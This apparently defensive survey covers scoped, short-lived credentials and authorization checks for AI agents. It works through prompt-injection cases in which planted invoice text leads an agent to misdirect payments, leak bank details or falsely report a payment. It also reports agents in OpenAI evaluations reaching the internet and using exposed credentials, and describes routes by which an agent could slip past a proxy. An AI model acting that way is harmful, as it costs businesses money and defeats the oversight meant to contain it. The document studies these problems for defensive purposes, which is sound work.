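A proxy limits an agent only if the agent can't get the key from somewhere else and use it directly. If an old copy of the accounting key remains in a `.env` file, a compromised agent can use it to call all 60 endpoints without going through the proxy. A company that moves to a broker should therefore give the broker a new key and revoke the old one. Deleting the file isn't enough, as the second LiteLLM compromise showed.

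Hartman also recommends firewall rules that block direct connections from agents to the services behind the broker, because a compromised agent won't voluntarily use the proxy. A company can also point the service's domain name to the proxy, but software that has the service's real network address can bypass this redirection. Neither measure stops an outsider with the key from calling the service from another network.

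The company can catch such calls by comparing the service's log with the broker's. A call that appears only in the service's log suggests that someone has used the key outside the broker. Hartman also suggests storing fake credentials that trigger an alarm when anyone tries to use them. Shared development machines are harder to protect, because administrators often can't restrict each program's network access, and an agent may find keys in another program's files or memory.

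The agent could also obtain a key if the proxy's policy lets it call an accounting-service endpoint that creates API keys, because the reply will contain the new key. Jin and colleagues' broker removes credentials from replies, but such a filter could miss a key in an unfamiliar format, so blocking the endpoint is safer.

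## How much less can a thief do with a narrow, short-lived token?

A thief can do less with a ticket than with a master credential because the ticket soon expires, works on fewer endpoints and may not work without a private key. How much each limit helps depends on how fast the thief acts and whether the thief can get another ticket.

### Endpoint-minutes

Suppose the company replaces the payments agent's API key every 90 days, which is already better than a key with no expiry date. A simple measure of exposure multiplies the number of endpoints a credential opens by the number of minutes it works:

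```text
90-day key:         60 endpoints × 129,600 minutes = 7,776,000
two-minute ticket:   1 endpoint  ×       2 minutes =         2
```

By this measure the key exposes 3,888,000 times as much as the ticket. The narrower scope contributes a factor of 60 and the shorter lifetime a factor of 64,800.

A thief rarely copies a credential at the moment of issue. If the theft is equally likely at any point in a lifetime L, the average time left is half the lifetime:

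```text
average time left = (1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2
```

On average, the thief can therefore use the key for 45 days and the ticket for one minute. Each is half the credential's full lifetime, so the ratio between them stays the same.

The agent often has no live ticket to steal. If it pays 50 invoices a day and uses one two-minute ticket for each, it has a live ticket for 100 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A thief who copies the agent's memory at a random moment has about a 7% chance of finding a live ticket, whereas the API key is always there.

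Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, considers 100 agents that each do 1,000 two-minute tasks a day with 15-minute tokens, and calculates that stolen tokens would outlive their tasks by 21,666 agent-hours a day. The multiplication is right, but 1,000 two-minute tasks take more than 33 hours. An agent that worked without a break would finish 720 a day. If its software kept old tokens, it would have on average 6.5 live ones left over from finished tasks. With two-minute tokens it would have none, so Artis, who is promoting a token design of this kind, is right that shorter lifetimes leave a thief less to use.

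### Why the ratio misleads

A thief may need only one call to `POST /payments`, which takes less than a second, to cause the whole loss. In September 2026, one group that hrbrmstr observed used stolen credentials to make 34 calls to Amazon's cloud in a single second. At that rate, a thief could make about 4,000 calls in two minutes. If the token allowed any payment, the thief could empty the company's account long before the token expired.

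The effects of lifetime, scope and key binding look like this for a thief who copies a credential once:

| Credential | Endpoint-minutes | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 endpoints, 90 days | 7,776,000 | Anything the account allows, for 45 days on average |
| 1 endpoint, 90 days | 129,600 | Send payments, for 45 days on average |
| 60 endpoints, 2 minutes | 120 | Anything the account allows, if the thief is quick |
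| 1 endpoint, 2 minutes | 2 | Send payments, if the thief is quick |
| Any of these, bound to a private key the thief can't use | 0 | Nothing |

The two middle cases show the weakness of counting endpoint-minutes. A two-minute token for all 60 endpoints scores about a thousand times better than a 90-day token for payments alone, but it may be more dangerous because the thief could use it to add a new user before it expires.

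The security company Sysdig described an intrusion in which attackers found test credentials in a public storage bucket, gave themselves more permissions and moved through 19 identities in the victim's AWS account. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) quotes Sysdig's finding that the attackers took eight minutes to get from the stolen credentials to running their own code on Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs. They then started a machine that would have cost the victim $23,600 a month. A 15-minute token with the same permissions would have lasted long enough for them to get in, and its expiry wouldn't have affected the other identities they had taken over.

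A narrow scope can also limit a thief on its own. The decoy credentials that hrbrmstr planted belonged to a role whose policy denied every action. AWS still let thieves confirm that the credentials were live, because that check works without any permissions, but it refused everything else they tried.

For payments, the most useful limits are those on arguments and number of uses. A thief who copies a ticket that works once, for 1,250 euros to vendor V-204 against invoice 17, can only make the payment the company intended to make. Cutting that ticket's lifetime from two minutes to one adds little protection. If a ticket allows payments to any vendor, a shorter lifetime could save the whole balance, but only if the ticket expires before the thief uses it.

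### How soon thieves use a stolen key

Researchers measure how quickly thieves act by planting canary credentials, which are working keys that give little or no useful access and raise an alarm when someone tries them. The tests differ mainly in where the researchers left the keys.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a decoy AI server that its researchers ran for five days in May with AWS keys in the server's `.env` file. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) reports a test in which the company put 75 keys in private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The security company Clutch and the consultancy Cybenari each ran a test that scattered keys across many public sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) summarizes Clutch's test, and ThreatDown's *Gone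 in 60 seconds* covers Cybenari's.

| Test | Where the keys were | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr | Configuration files on decoy servers | 10 seconds after the theft |
| CyberDesserts | `.env` file on a decoy AI server | 30 to 105 seconds after the theft in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Cybenari, reported by ThreatDown | GitHub | 127 seconds after the leak |
| | npm and PyPI, two public code libraries | Under 60 seconds and 119 seconds |
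| | Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes |
| | A web server | 47 hours |
| | Docker Hub, a library of packaged programs | 6.9 days |
| Clutch, reported by Help Net Security | GitHub and Docker Hub | A few minutes |
| | PyPI and Pastebin | Several hours |
| | GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and others | 1 to 5 days |
| | npm | No use |
| Codatus | GitHub repositories that had just become public | 6 minutes at the earliest, usually about 8 |

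The tests on decoy servers measure from when someone reads the key, while the others measure from when the key becomes public and so include the time before anyone finds it. Cybenari and Clutch also got opposite results for npm and very different ones for Docker Hub, so relying on the figure for any one site would be unwise. But both agree with Codatus that a key on GitHub is safe for only a few minutes.

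The first user of a leaked key may not be a thief. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub and received many alerts within minutes, almost all of them from one company. In the Codatus test, 126 of the 139 outside uses came from one operation that only checked that the keys worked. It kept checking for a day, and Codatus can't say what its operators wanted the keys for.

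The decoy servers are the better guide to tickets, because a two-minute ticket is unlikely to reach a public code library while it still works. It is more likely to leak from an agent's files, memory or logs, where the thief's software can read and use it at once.

### Which lifetimes are worth having

These delays allow a rough estimate of how often a stolen token still works. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime L and first uses it after a delay d, the chance that it has not expired is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L.

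| Delay before first use | 60-second ticket | 2-minute ticket | 15-minute token | 1-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 83% | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99% |
| 105 seconds | 0% | 13% | 88% | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 0% | 0% | 47% | 87% |
| 37 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a 60-second ticket usually expires too late to stop the fastest attack software. Cutting the lifetime to ten seconds would help, but slow networks and small clock errors would then break legitimate calls. Key binding and limits on arguments are better defenses against attacks that fast.

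A token lifetime of minutes matters more after the thief's first call. One visitor to the CyberDesserts server tried its stolen key after 74 seconds, then spent about six minutes testing which AWS services the key could access. It tested file storage about a minute after the first call, email after three or four minutes and text notifications after five or six. A two-minute token would have expired before the storage test, even if the visitor had copied it at the moment of issue. A fresh 15-minute token would have lasted through all the tests.

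A five-minute clock tolerance like that of Kerberos would eliminate these gains, because a 60-second ticket would keep working for longer than any of the six quick cases needed. A company that shortens its tickets to a minute should also keep its servers' clocks closely synchronized and allow only a few seconds of error.

A one-hour lifetime is short enough to defeat thieves who sell stolen tokens. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* examines a batch of data from 5,871 infected computers that criminals released on August 2, 2026. By then, 397 of the 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services had expired, but only 616 of the 9,829 for Google's had. Okta checked the expiry dates and didn't try the tokens, so some of the unexpired ones may have stopped working for other reasons. The tokens came from people's browsers, not from agents, but an agent's token sold on the same market would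 expire in the same way.

The largest gain comes from having any expiry date at all. In August 2026 Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reported that 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked. The 2,903 live keys whose creation dates the company could find had a median age of five years. Only 25 were less than 30 days old, so a 30-day limit would have disabled more than 99% of them. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found 1,748 working keys for 14 services in the code of public websites, where the keys had been visible for 12 months on average. About half of them disappeared from the sites within two weeks after the researchers emailed the owners.

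Revocation is slower than these thieves because someone has to notice the theft first, whereas an expiry date takes effect even if nobody does. CyberDesserts says AWS typically takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver the log entries a security team would look at. In the Codatus test, AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to automatically restrict exposed keys. Truffle Security found 929 keys that AWS had already restricted in this way but that were still live because their owners hadn't deleted them. AWS had flagged 112 of them at least three years earlier.

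### A thief who stays

All of this assumes that the thief copies a credential and leaves, rather than continuing to run code on the agent's machine.

For web pages that hold OAuth tokens, *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, recommends short lifetimes, narrow scopes and sender-constrained tokens against a single theft. But malicious code that stays on the page can copy the current token every ten seconds, so the attacker always has a fresh one. It can also ignore the existing tokens and request new ones through the user's login session. The document concludes that neither short lifetimes nor DPoP helps against such requests, since the attacker can supply their own new key pair for DPoP.

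An agent's machine isn't a browser, but the same reasoning applies. If a thief controls the payments agent's machine for a period D and can request tickets throughout, the thief can collect one last ticket just before losing access. The total window is therefore:

```text
window = D + L
```

A five-hour intrusion gives the thief a window of five hours and two minutes with two-minute tickets, and six hours with one-hour tokens. The difference is small because most of the window is the intrusion itself. The short lifetime helps once the company removes the thief from the machine. With the 90-day key, the thief could continue from another computer for weeks unless someone also revoked the key.

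Short-lived tickets also force the thief to keep requesting new ones. Five hours of continuous access takes at least 150 two-minute tickets, and the ticket-granting service logs and checks each request. If an agent that normally pays 50 invoices a day requests 150 tickets in an afternoon, the service can detect this and refuse the next request, which leaves the thief with at most two minutes of access.

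This works only if the thief can't also steal what the agent uses to get its tickets. Okta notes that many of the short-lived tokens in its data came from longer-lived refresh tokens, which let an app get new tokens without another login and which malware can also steal. A thief who copies a refresh token no longer needs to be on the machine. An agent that stores one beside its two-minute tickets has, in effect, a credential that lasts as long as the refresh token.

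Key binding further limits what a thief can do if the private key can't leave the machine. The thief can use the key during the intrusion, but once removed can use only proofs signed in advance. The ticket-granting service must also accept only a key it already associates with this agent. In the payments example, the agent's software created a new key pair for the task. A thief on the machine could do the same, get a ticket bound to the new key, and use both from elsewhere until the ticket expires two minutes later.

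### Temporary credentials with broad access

Cloud platforms already give many agents temporary credentials, but what a thief can do with them depends heavily on their permissions. The security company BeyondTrust published research in September 2026 that shows this in Amazon's AgentCore. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia found a way to run commands in the sandbox where an agent executes code, using only a specially written software package name. If the customer had given the sandbox a role, the commands could also obtain temporary credentials with all of that role's permissions.

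AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the virtual machine under the sandbox can fetch credentials for its role, and that commands run inside the sandbox can make the same request. The attacker therefore didn't need to break the system that issues the credentials. AWS (2026) says in its security notice that version 1.18.1 of its toolkit fixes the flaw, and advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass text from a model to the affected function.

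The fix closes this route, but the next flaw of the same kind would expose the same credentials. Their short lifetime helps if someone finds them in a log the next day, but it does little against an attacker who is still in the sandbox and can fetch replacements. The Sysdig intrusion also shows how much a fast attacker can do with one set.

Broad roles are also easy to acquire by accident. PointGuard AI's *Bedrock Agents Escaped the Sandbox and Shared Each Other’s Memories* reports, among separate findings from March 2026, that AgentCore's starter toolkit created a default role with wide access to file storage, databases and AWS's store of secrets. Access to stored secrets is particularly bad because a thief can use a temporary credential to read permanent ones, which still work after the temporary one expires. Limiting the role to one storage folder would protect a customer far more than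 cutting the lifetime of its credentials from an hour to 15 minutes.

### The "Delegation Without Trust" experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tried to measure the effect of scope directly. They wrote a credential broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and their tools. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the receiving agent's workload identity. The broker also checks every tool call against the token.

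They then generated 2,000 random handoffs in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, and counted how many actions an attacker could reach by taking over the sub-agent. When the main agent passed on its own broad bearer token, the attacker could always reach all 8,100. With the broker, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions.

That is a reduction by a factor of 5,400, but the number depends on the setup. The sub-tasks in the experiment contained 1.5 actions on average, and the broker allowed exactly those. If the environment had contained 81,000 actions, the factor would have been ten times larger with the same broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that the attacker could still take only the actions the task needed. Even one or two actions can let a thief do a lot of harm if one of them is a payment to any vendor.

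They also attacked the broker in 11 ways, such as forging a token with a guessed secret, removing a token's restrictions and using an expired token, and every attack failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random and altered tokens they sent. Random guesses would practically never match an HMAC signature, so this result mostly shows that the code had no obvious bug that let malformed tokens through.

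In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi had assumed from the start that agents' identities were secure, and they say this result confirms that assumption. For a company with real agents, it is the most important result in the experiment. A thief who copies a token from a log doesn't have the agent's identity, but one who controls the agent's machine usually does, and then only the token's scope and lifetime limit the damage.

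The experiment used no language model, and the broker handled simplified pairs of tools and resources instead of real API requests. A real broker would have to translate each request into such a pair, and mistakes in that translation could let an attacker do more than the token should allow. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code for others to attack.

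## Do narrow tokens help when the agent itself misuses them?

Narrow tokens stop a misled agent from making calls its task doesn't need, but they don't stop harmful calls of a kind the task requires.

### What endpoint binding stops

Suppose the payments agent holds tickets for its three endpoints, with no limits on arguments, and reads an invoice that contains planted text:

| What the text leads the agent to attempt | Does endpoint binding stop it? | What else would help |
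|---|---|---|
| Delete a vendor | Yes | Not needed |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Yes | Not needed |
| Pay a different vendor | No | A limit on the payee |
| Pay 12,500 euros instead of 1,250 | No | A limit on the amount |
| Pay invoice 17 twice | No | A record of paid invoices |
| Email a vendor's bank details to an outsider, if the agent also has a ticket for sending email | No | A limit on recipients, or a rule against combining the two permissions |
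| Tell Ana that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't | No | A look at the accounting service's own records |

Where endpoint binding applies, it works even if the model is completely fooled. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test that put a forged record in four models' context to get them to make a forbidden call. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the call in at least 99% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. No attempt succeeded, because a program outside the model refused any high-risk call without a valid token. This follows from the design, as long as every call goes through the program. The program also interfered little with authorized work, as the three models that attempted the forbidden call completed about 98% of the deletions they were allowed to make.

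A ticket limits only the calls that an agent makes with it. According to OpenAI, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations got onto the internet in July 2026 and used credentials left exposed by users of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other services. Narrow tickets don't remove keys exposed elsewhere, so the owners of those keys still have to find and revoke them.

### Access to a tool isn't permission for every call

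Developers often choose an agent's tools and leave the details of each call to the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that the agent becomes a confused deputy unless something outside the model also authorizes those details. For a refund tool, that means deciding whether the agent may refund this amount to this account.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of four toolkits. LangChain, its companion LangGraph and LlamaIndex are general toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All four let developers restrict an agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's remote servers, which the audit didn't cover, may run other checks.

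To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call of the kind a misled model would produce, which changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The account number had the right format, so LangChain ran the call and a mock payment system made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that makes four checks and refuses the call if any of them fails:

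1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, is on a list of permitted values.
3. Any amount of money is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. The call has a key that prevents duplicates, if the policy requires one.

ScopeGate refused the call because the attacker's account wasn't on the merchant's list. It also refused all 48 attempts in a set of hand-written tricks, such as invisible characters in account numbers. One trick had exposed a bug in an earlier version by using `NaN` ("not a number"), a value that software can use to represent an invalid number. Any comparison of `NaN` with a ceiling is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets it through. A rule that accepts only amounts within the range refuses it.

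Another model then attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds, seeing the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, all ten legitimate calls went through. The tests were small, but the attacker adapted to the defense, which is rare in this literature.

The choice of model affects how often such a check is needed. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The wording of the planted text also mattered. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the text was crude, and in every trial when the text presented the action as part of the user's task.

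A list of permitted values still allows misuse within the list. If the payments agent may pay any of 300 approved vendors, a dishonest vendor on the list could plant text that redirects another vendor's payment to itself. To prevent this, the check has to compare the payee with the vendor the task is meant to pay.

### Two harmless permissions can combine

An agent that can read private data and send messages can leak the data, even if neither permission is dangerous alone. The payments agent has to read vendors' bank details, and the company might also let it email vendors about late invoices. Planted text could then lead it to email one vendor's bank details to another.

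A server that checks one token at a time can't catch this, because the accounting service receives a permitted request for a vendor's record and the email service receives a permitted message. Another program has to track both. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes rules that prohibit dangerous combinations, along with a limit on each role's permissions and a classifier that identifies the task.

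Such a rule should also apply after the tokens expire. If it applies only while an agent holds both permissions, the agent could read the bank details, wait 30 seconds for that token to expire, and then request permission to send email. The details would still be in the model's context. The issuer therefore needs to record what the agent has read during the session, as well as which tokens are still valid.

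### AgentCap's checks

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao of Virginia Tech add checks on arguments and combinations to narrow, short-lived tokens. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for each tool call, and a gateway checks the token just before the call runs. Each token specifies one agent, action, resource, session and purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.

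In AgentCap's policy language, rules for the payments agent might look like this:

```text
grant pay_supplier {
  action:       write
  resource:     "accounting/payments"
  intent:       [pay_invoice]
  trust:        >= 0.8
  requires:     [read_invoice, read_vendor]
  ttl:          30s
  budget:       1
  bound_params: [vendor, amount]
}

deny_combination no_leaks {
  bank_details + outside_messages
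}
```

The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap hasn't already shut the agent out for earlier violations.
2. The policy covers the tool.
3. The protected arguments, listed in `bound_params`, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds tokens for the steps that must come first.
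7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

The declared purpose gives little protection by itself, because the model writes it and a misled model can still write `pay_invoice`. Argument provenance, the check on where arguments came from, matters much more. AgentCap treats the user's request as trusted, and the policy's author labels each field that tools return as trusted or untrusted. If a protected value appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses the call. It accepts a value from a document if the same value also appears in a trusted source.

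For the payments agent, someone has to choose these labels carefully, because a mistake would let the attack through. If Ana asks it to pay invoice 17 without naming the vendor or the amount, both values come from data the agent retrieves. The vendor number in the accounting service's own record may deserve trust, but a note the supplier typed doesn't.

The trust score limits repeated attempts. It starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal cuts it by 30%. After a second refusal, the agent loses permission to make changes, and after a third it loses all access. Each normal call raises the score by 1% of its distance from 1. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, payments require a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal would block them until about 80 normal calls had restored the score. An attacker who couldn't redirect money might still use planted text to stop the company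 from paying its bills.

### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 attacked versions with instructions planted in the data that tools return. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks that try to cause direct harm or steal data. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

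| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Loss on tasks with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

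These are large reductions for a modest loss of useful work. But the zeros don't show that the policies had no gaps. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 worked under the same policies, and some attacks on GPT-4o got through. They fell into three groups:

- Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.
- Some changed an argument that the policy didn't protect.
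- Some placed a value in a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

An attacker who studied the policy would look for unprotected arguments and unlabeled fields. The benchmarks' attacks weren't written to defeat AgentCap, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work. They also ran each condition only once, so the results don't show how much the rates vary between runs.

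They wrote the policies by hand, using the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks, and didn't change them after the tests began. They therefore couldn't tune the policies to the results, but seeing the tasks beforehand made the policies easier to write than they would be at a company, where employees give agents tasks nobody foresaw.

AgentCap's policies also affect its comparison with *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model writes a policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the two systems stopped attacks about equally well, but AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks with no attack and 74.88% under attack, compared with Progent's 68.04% and 59.64%. Progent often refused legitimate calls whose arguments the generated policy didn't cover. AgentCap's advantage came at least partly from people who had read the task descriptions and written the rules in advance.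 Shi and colleagues found little loss of useful work in their own tests, so the two teams disagree about how much legitimate work Progent blocks.

In a smaller test, the one most relevant to short-lived tokens, an agent in a single controlled scenario had a legitimate job and also attempted three malicious calls. AgentCap let it finish the job and refused all three. A simpler version limited only the token's lifetime and number of calls. Those limits can't distinguish a legitimate call from a malicious one, and this version let eight calls through before reaching its limit.

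In other test scenarios, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to expand delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session, as well as both forbidden combinations.

Rules about combinations can also block legitimate work by accident. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found that no agent could delete a customer, because deletion required a second permission and the rules prohibited combining the two. An administrator reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this.

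The checks are fast. AgentCap took a median of 67 microseconds to issue a token, 80 to verify one and 151 to verify a chain of three handoffs.

### Checking a call against the user's request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, try to avoid hand-written policies altogether. They argue that OAuth grants permission for a type of action, such as transferring money, when the user wanted one particular transfer. Structured permissions can specify an exact amount, but only if someone knows it in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to check their Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. Nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

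Their system, PAuth, would handle that request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program. It works only from the request and descriptions of the available tools, so text planted elsewhere can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines calls to that bank. Chase's part permits a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, if the balance is over 1,000 dollars.
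4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed record, called an envelope, that also states where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the transfer.

If planted text leads the agent to request 301 dollars, or a transfer to someone else, Chase asks the user before doing anything.

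Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that changed a value, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and would have asked the user about each one. With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without asking the user anything. The other 29 left out a value or referred to another document, and ran without questions only after the researchers rewrote them. Translating a task cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per server, depending on the model.

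If the translation is right, exact matching will refuse almost any altered call, so the 634 refusals mostly confirm that the code works. It matters more that two of the researchers read the translations of all 100 tasks and found them correct, but most of those tasks were clear and complete. One of the exceptions asked the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The resulting rule permits a refund to the sender of a recent payment of 10.00, but it can't check that the sender is a friend. If a stranger had recently sent the same amount, the rule might have approved refunding the stranger.

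PAuth could suit the payments agent. If Ana asked it to pay invoice 17, the accounting service could supply the vendor and the amount as signed fields, and a note in the invoice's free text couldn't change either. The agent would still pay a forged invoice that the service had accepted as genuine, because PAuth trusts each service's own data. Each server also has to receive the full text of the request, and the user has to read every request carefully before signing it.

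### Finding the smallest set of scopes

Most services offer only fixed OAuth scopes. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, designed a system that finds the smallest set of existing scopes for a task. The agent first submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to call. MiniScope then solves a small optimization problem:

```text
minimize    Σ cost(v) × x(v)
subject to  at least one chosen scope covers each planned operation
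```

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v permits. If two scopes both permit reading a calendar event, and one permits 6 operations and the other 30, MiniScope chooses the one that permits 6. The problem is harder when a plan has many steps and scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one scope.

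If the agent needs a scope that the user hasn't approved, MiniScope prompts the user. It keeps the user's real credentials and adds them to permitted calls, as a credential broker does.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose scopes for the same plans. The leading commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20 to 34%. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the agent's running time. The test requests were synthetic, but the researchers also examined real connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They found six that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools needed scopes that covered only 32. The extra permissions included changing and deleting email, although the connector's interface offered only reading.

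If planted text led an agent with read-only access to try to delete an email, MiniScope would catch the attempt, because deletion requires a new scope and the user would see the request. If the agent already had permission to send email, MiniScope wouldn't catch planted text that led it to write to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues say that they don't protect against misuse within a scope, and that finer limits would mean more questions for users. For the payments agent, MiniScope would help protect bank details from changes but wouldn't prevent a payment to the wrong vendor.

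### Who decides what the task needs?

MiniScope starts from the agent's own plan. If planted text changes that plan, the solver will correctly calculate the smallest set of scopes for the attacker's task, and only the user's answer to the permission request can keep the agent from getting those scopes. Surapani and colleagues also warn that when agents request access for each task, a manipulated prompt can lead to a broader request than the user intended. Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular to let a model set its own limits, because the text that corrupts the call can also corrupt the limit. ScopeGate's rules therefore have to come from people or from data that no model has influenced.

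Progent lets a model write the rules but restricts how they can change. The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, ordinary software that reasons about logical rules, then compares each new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect at once unless it permits any additional call, in which case someone has to approve it.

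In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On the Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. However, the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion in these tests to represent a careless user, so a dangerous change would take effect even if the solver flagged it. The low rates therefore show mainly that the planted text usually didn't influence the model writing the policies. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, though users can still approve a bad one by mistake.

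*ToolFence* (2026) uses a separate model as a judge. For each call, the judge compares the tool and its arguments with the user's original request, and refuses the call if it is uncertain. It can also receive a label showing whether each argument came from the user, a tool or the model. A judge handles unexpected tasks better than a fixed policy does. But it may also receive short excerpts of the tool's output as evidence, so text planted there can reach it.

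Another approach is to limit the agent's permissions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which does this for coding agents. The program that runs the agent sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. A sub-agent can later receive some of those permissions but no others. This is the stronger protection when a request makes clear what the agent will need. It works less well for a request such as "do what Alice's email says", because nobody can tell which permissions are needed without opening the email.

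Even an honest and careful chooser may not find one right set of permissions for a task, because two sets can both be enough without either containing the other. One might allow access to more files, for example, and the other to more mailboxes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one such minimal set for 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, and for 3% of tasks on Google's services. The researchers generated the tasks from the services' permission tables, so the rates for real work may differ. A solver can always choose the set that permits fewer operations, but that set may give access to more sensitive data, so someone at the company has to say which data matters more.

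The payments agent has an advantage here, because the company already keeps a separate record of what it should pay. Its ticket-granting service checks each payment against an approved purchase order, so whoever approves those orders decides what gets paid, and text in an invoice can't change an existing order. Many other tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint, have no equivalent record.

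## What do these schemes cost to run?

The main burdens of narrow, short-lived tokens are the extra requests to obtain them, the work that stops when an agent can't get one, and the staff time spent on policies and approvals. The cryptography takes very little time. *AGENTCAP*'s software issues a token in about 67 microseconds, and Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol can check its simplest tokens in 49 microseconds.

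### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each makes 20 API calls a minute. The number of tickets they need depends on whether they reuse them:

```text
one ticket per call:               1,000 × 20 / 60 s  = 333 tickets per second
three tickets, each for 5 minutes: 1,000 × 3 / 300 s  =  10 tickets per second
```

At AgentCap's speed, issuing 333 tickets a second would use about 2% of one processor core. The network adds more delay than the computation. If each ticket request takes 50 milliseconds, an agent that makes 20 requests a minute spends one second of that minute waiting. Most agents could tolerate that, since a single call to the language model took one to two seconds on average in Prakash's test. A proxy that inserts the key would add a network hop to every call.

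Hosted services also limit and charge for credential requests. By default, AWS allows 600 requests a second for temporary credentials, per account and region. If every call needed a new credential, 1,800 agents each making a call every three seconds would use the whole quota. AWS advises customers who exceed the limit to make credentials last longer, among other things, but this also gives a thief more time to use a stolen one.

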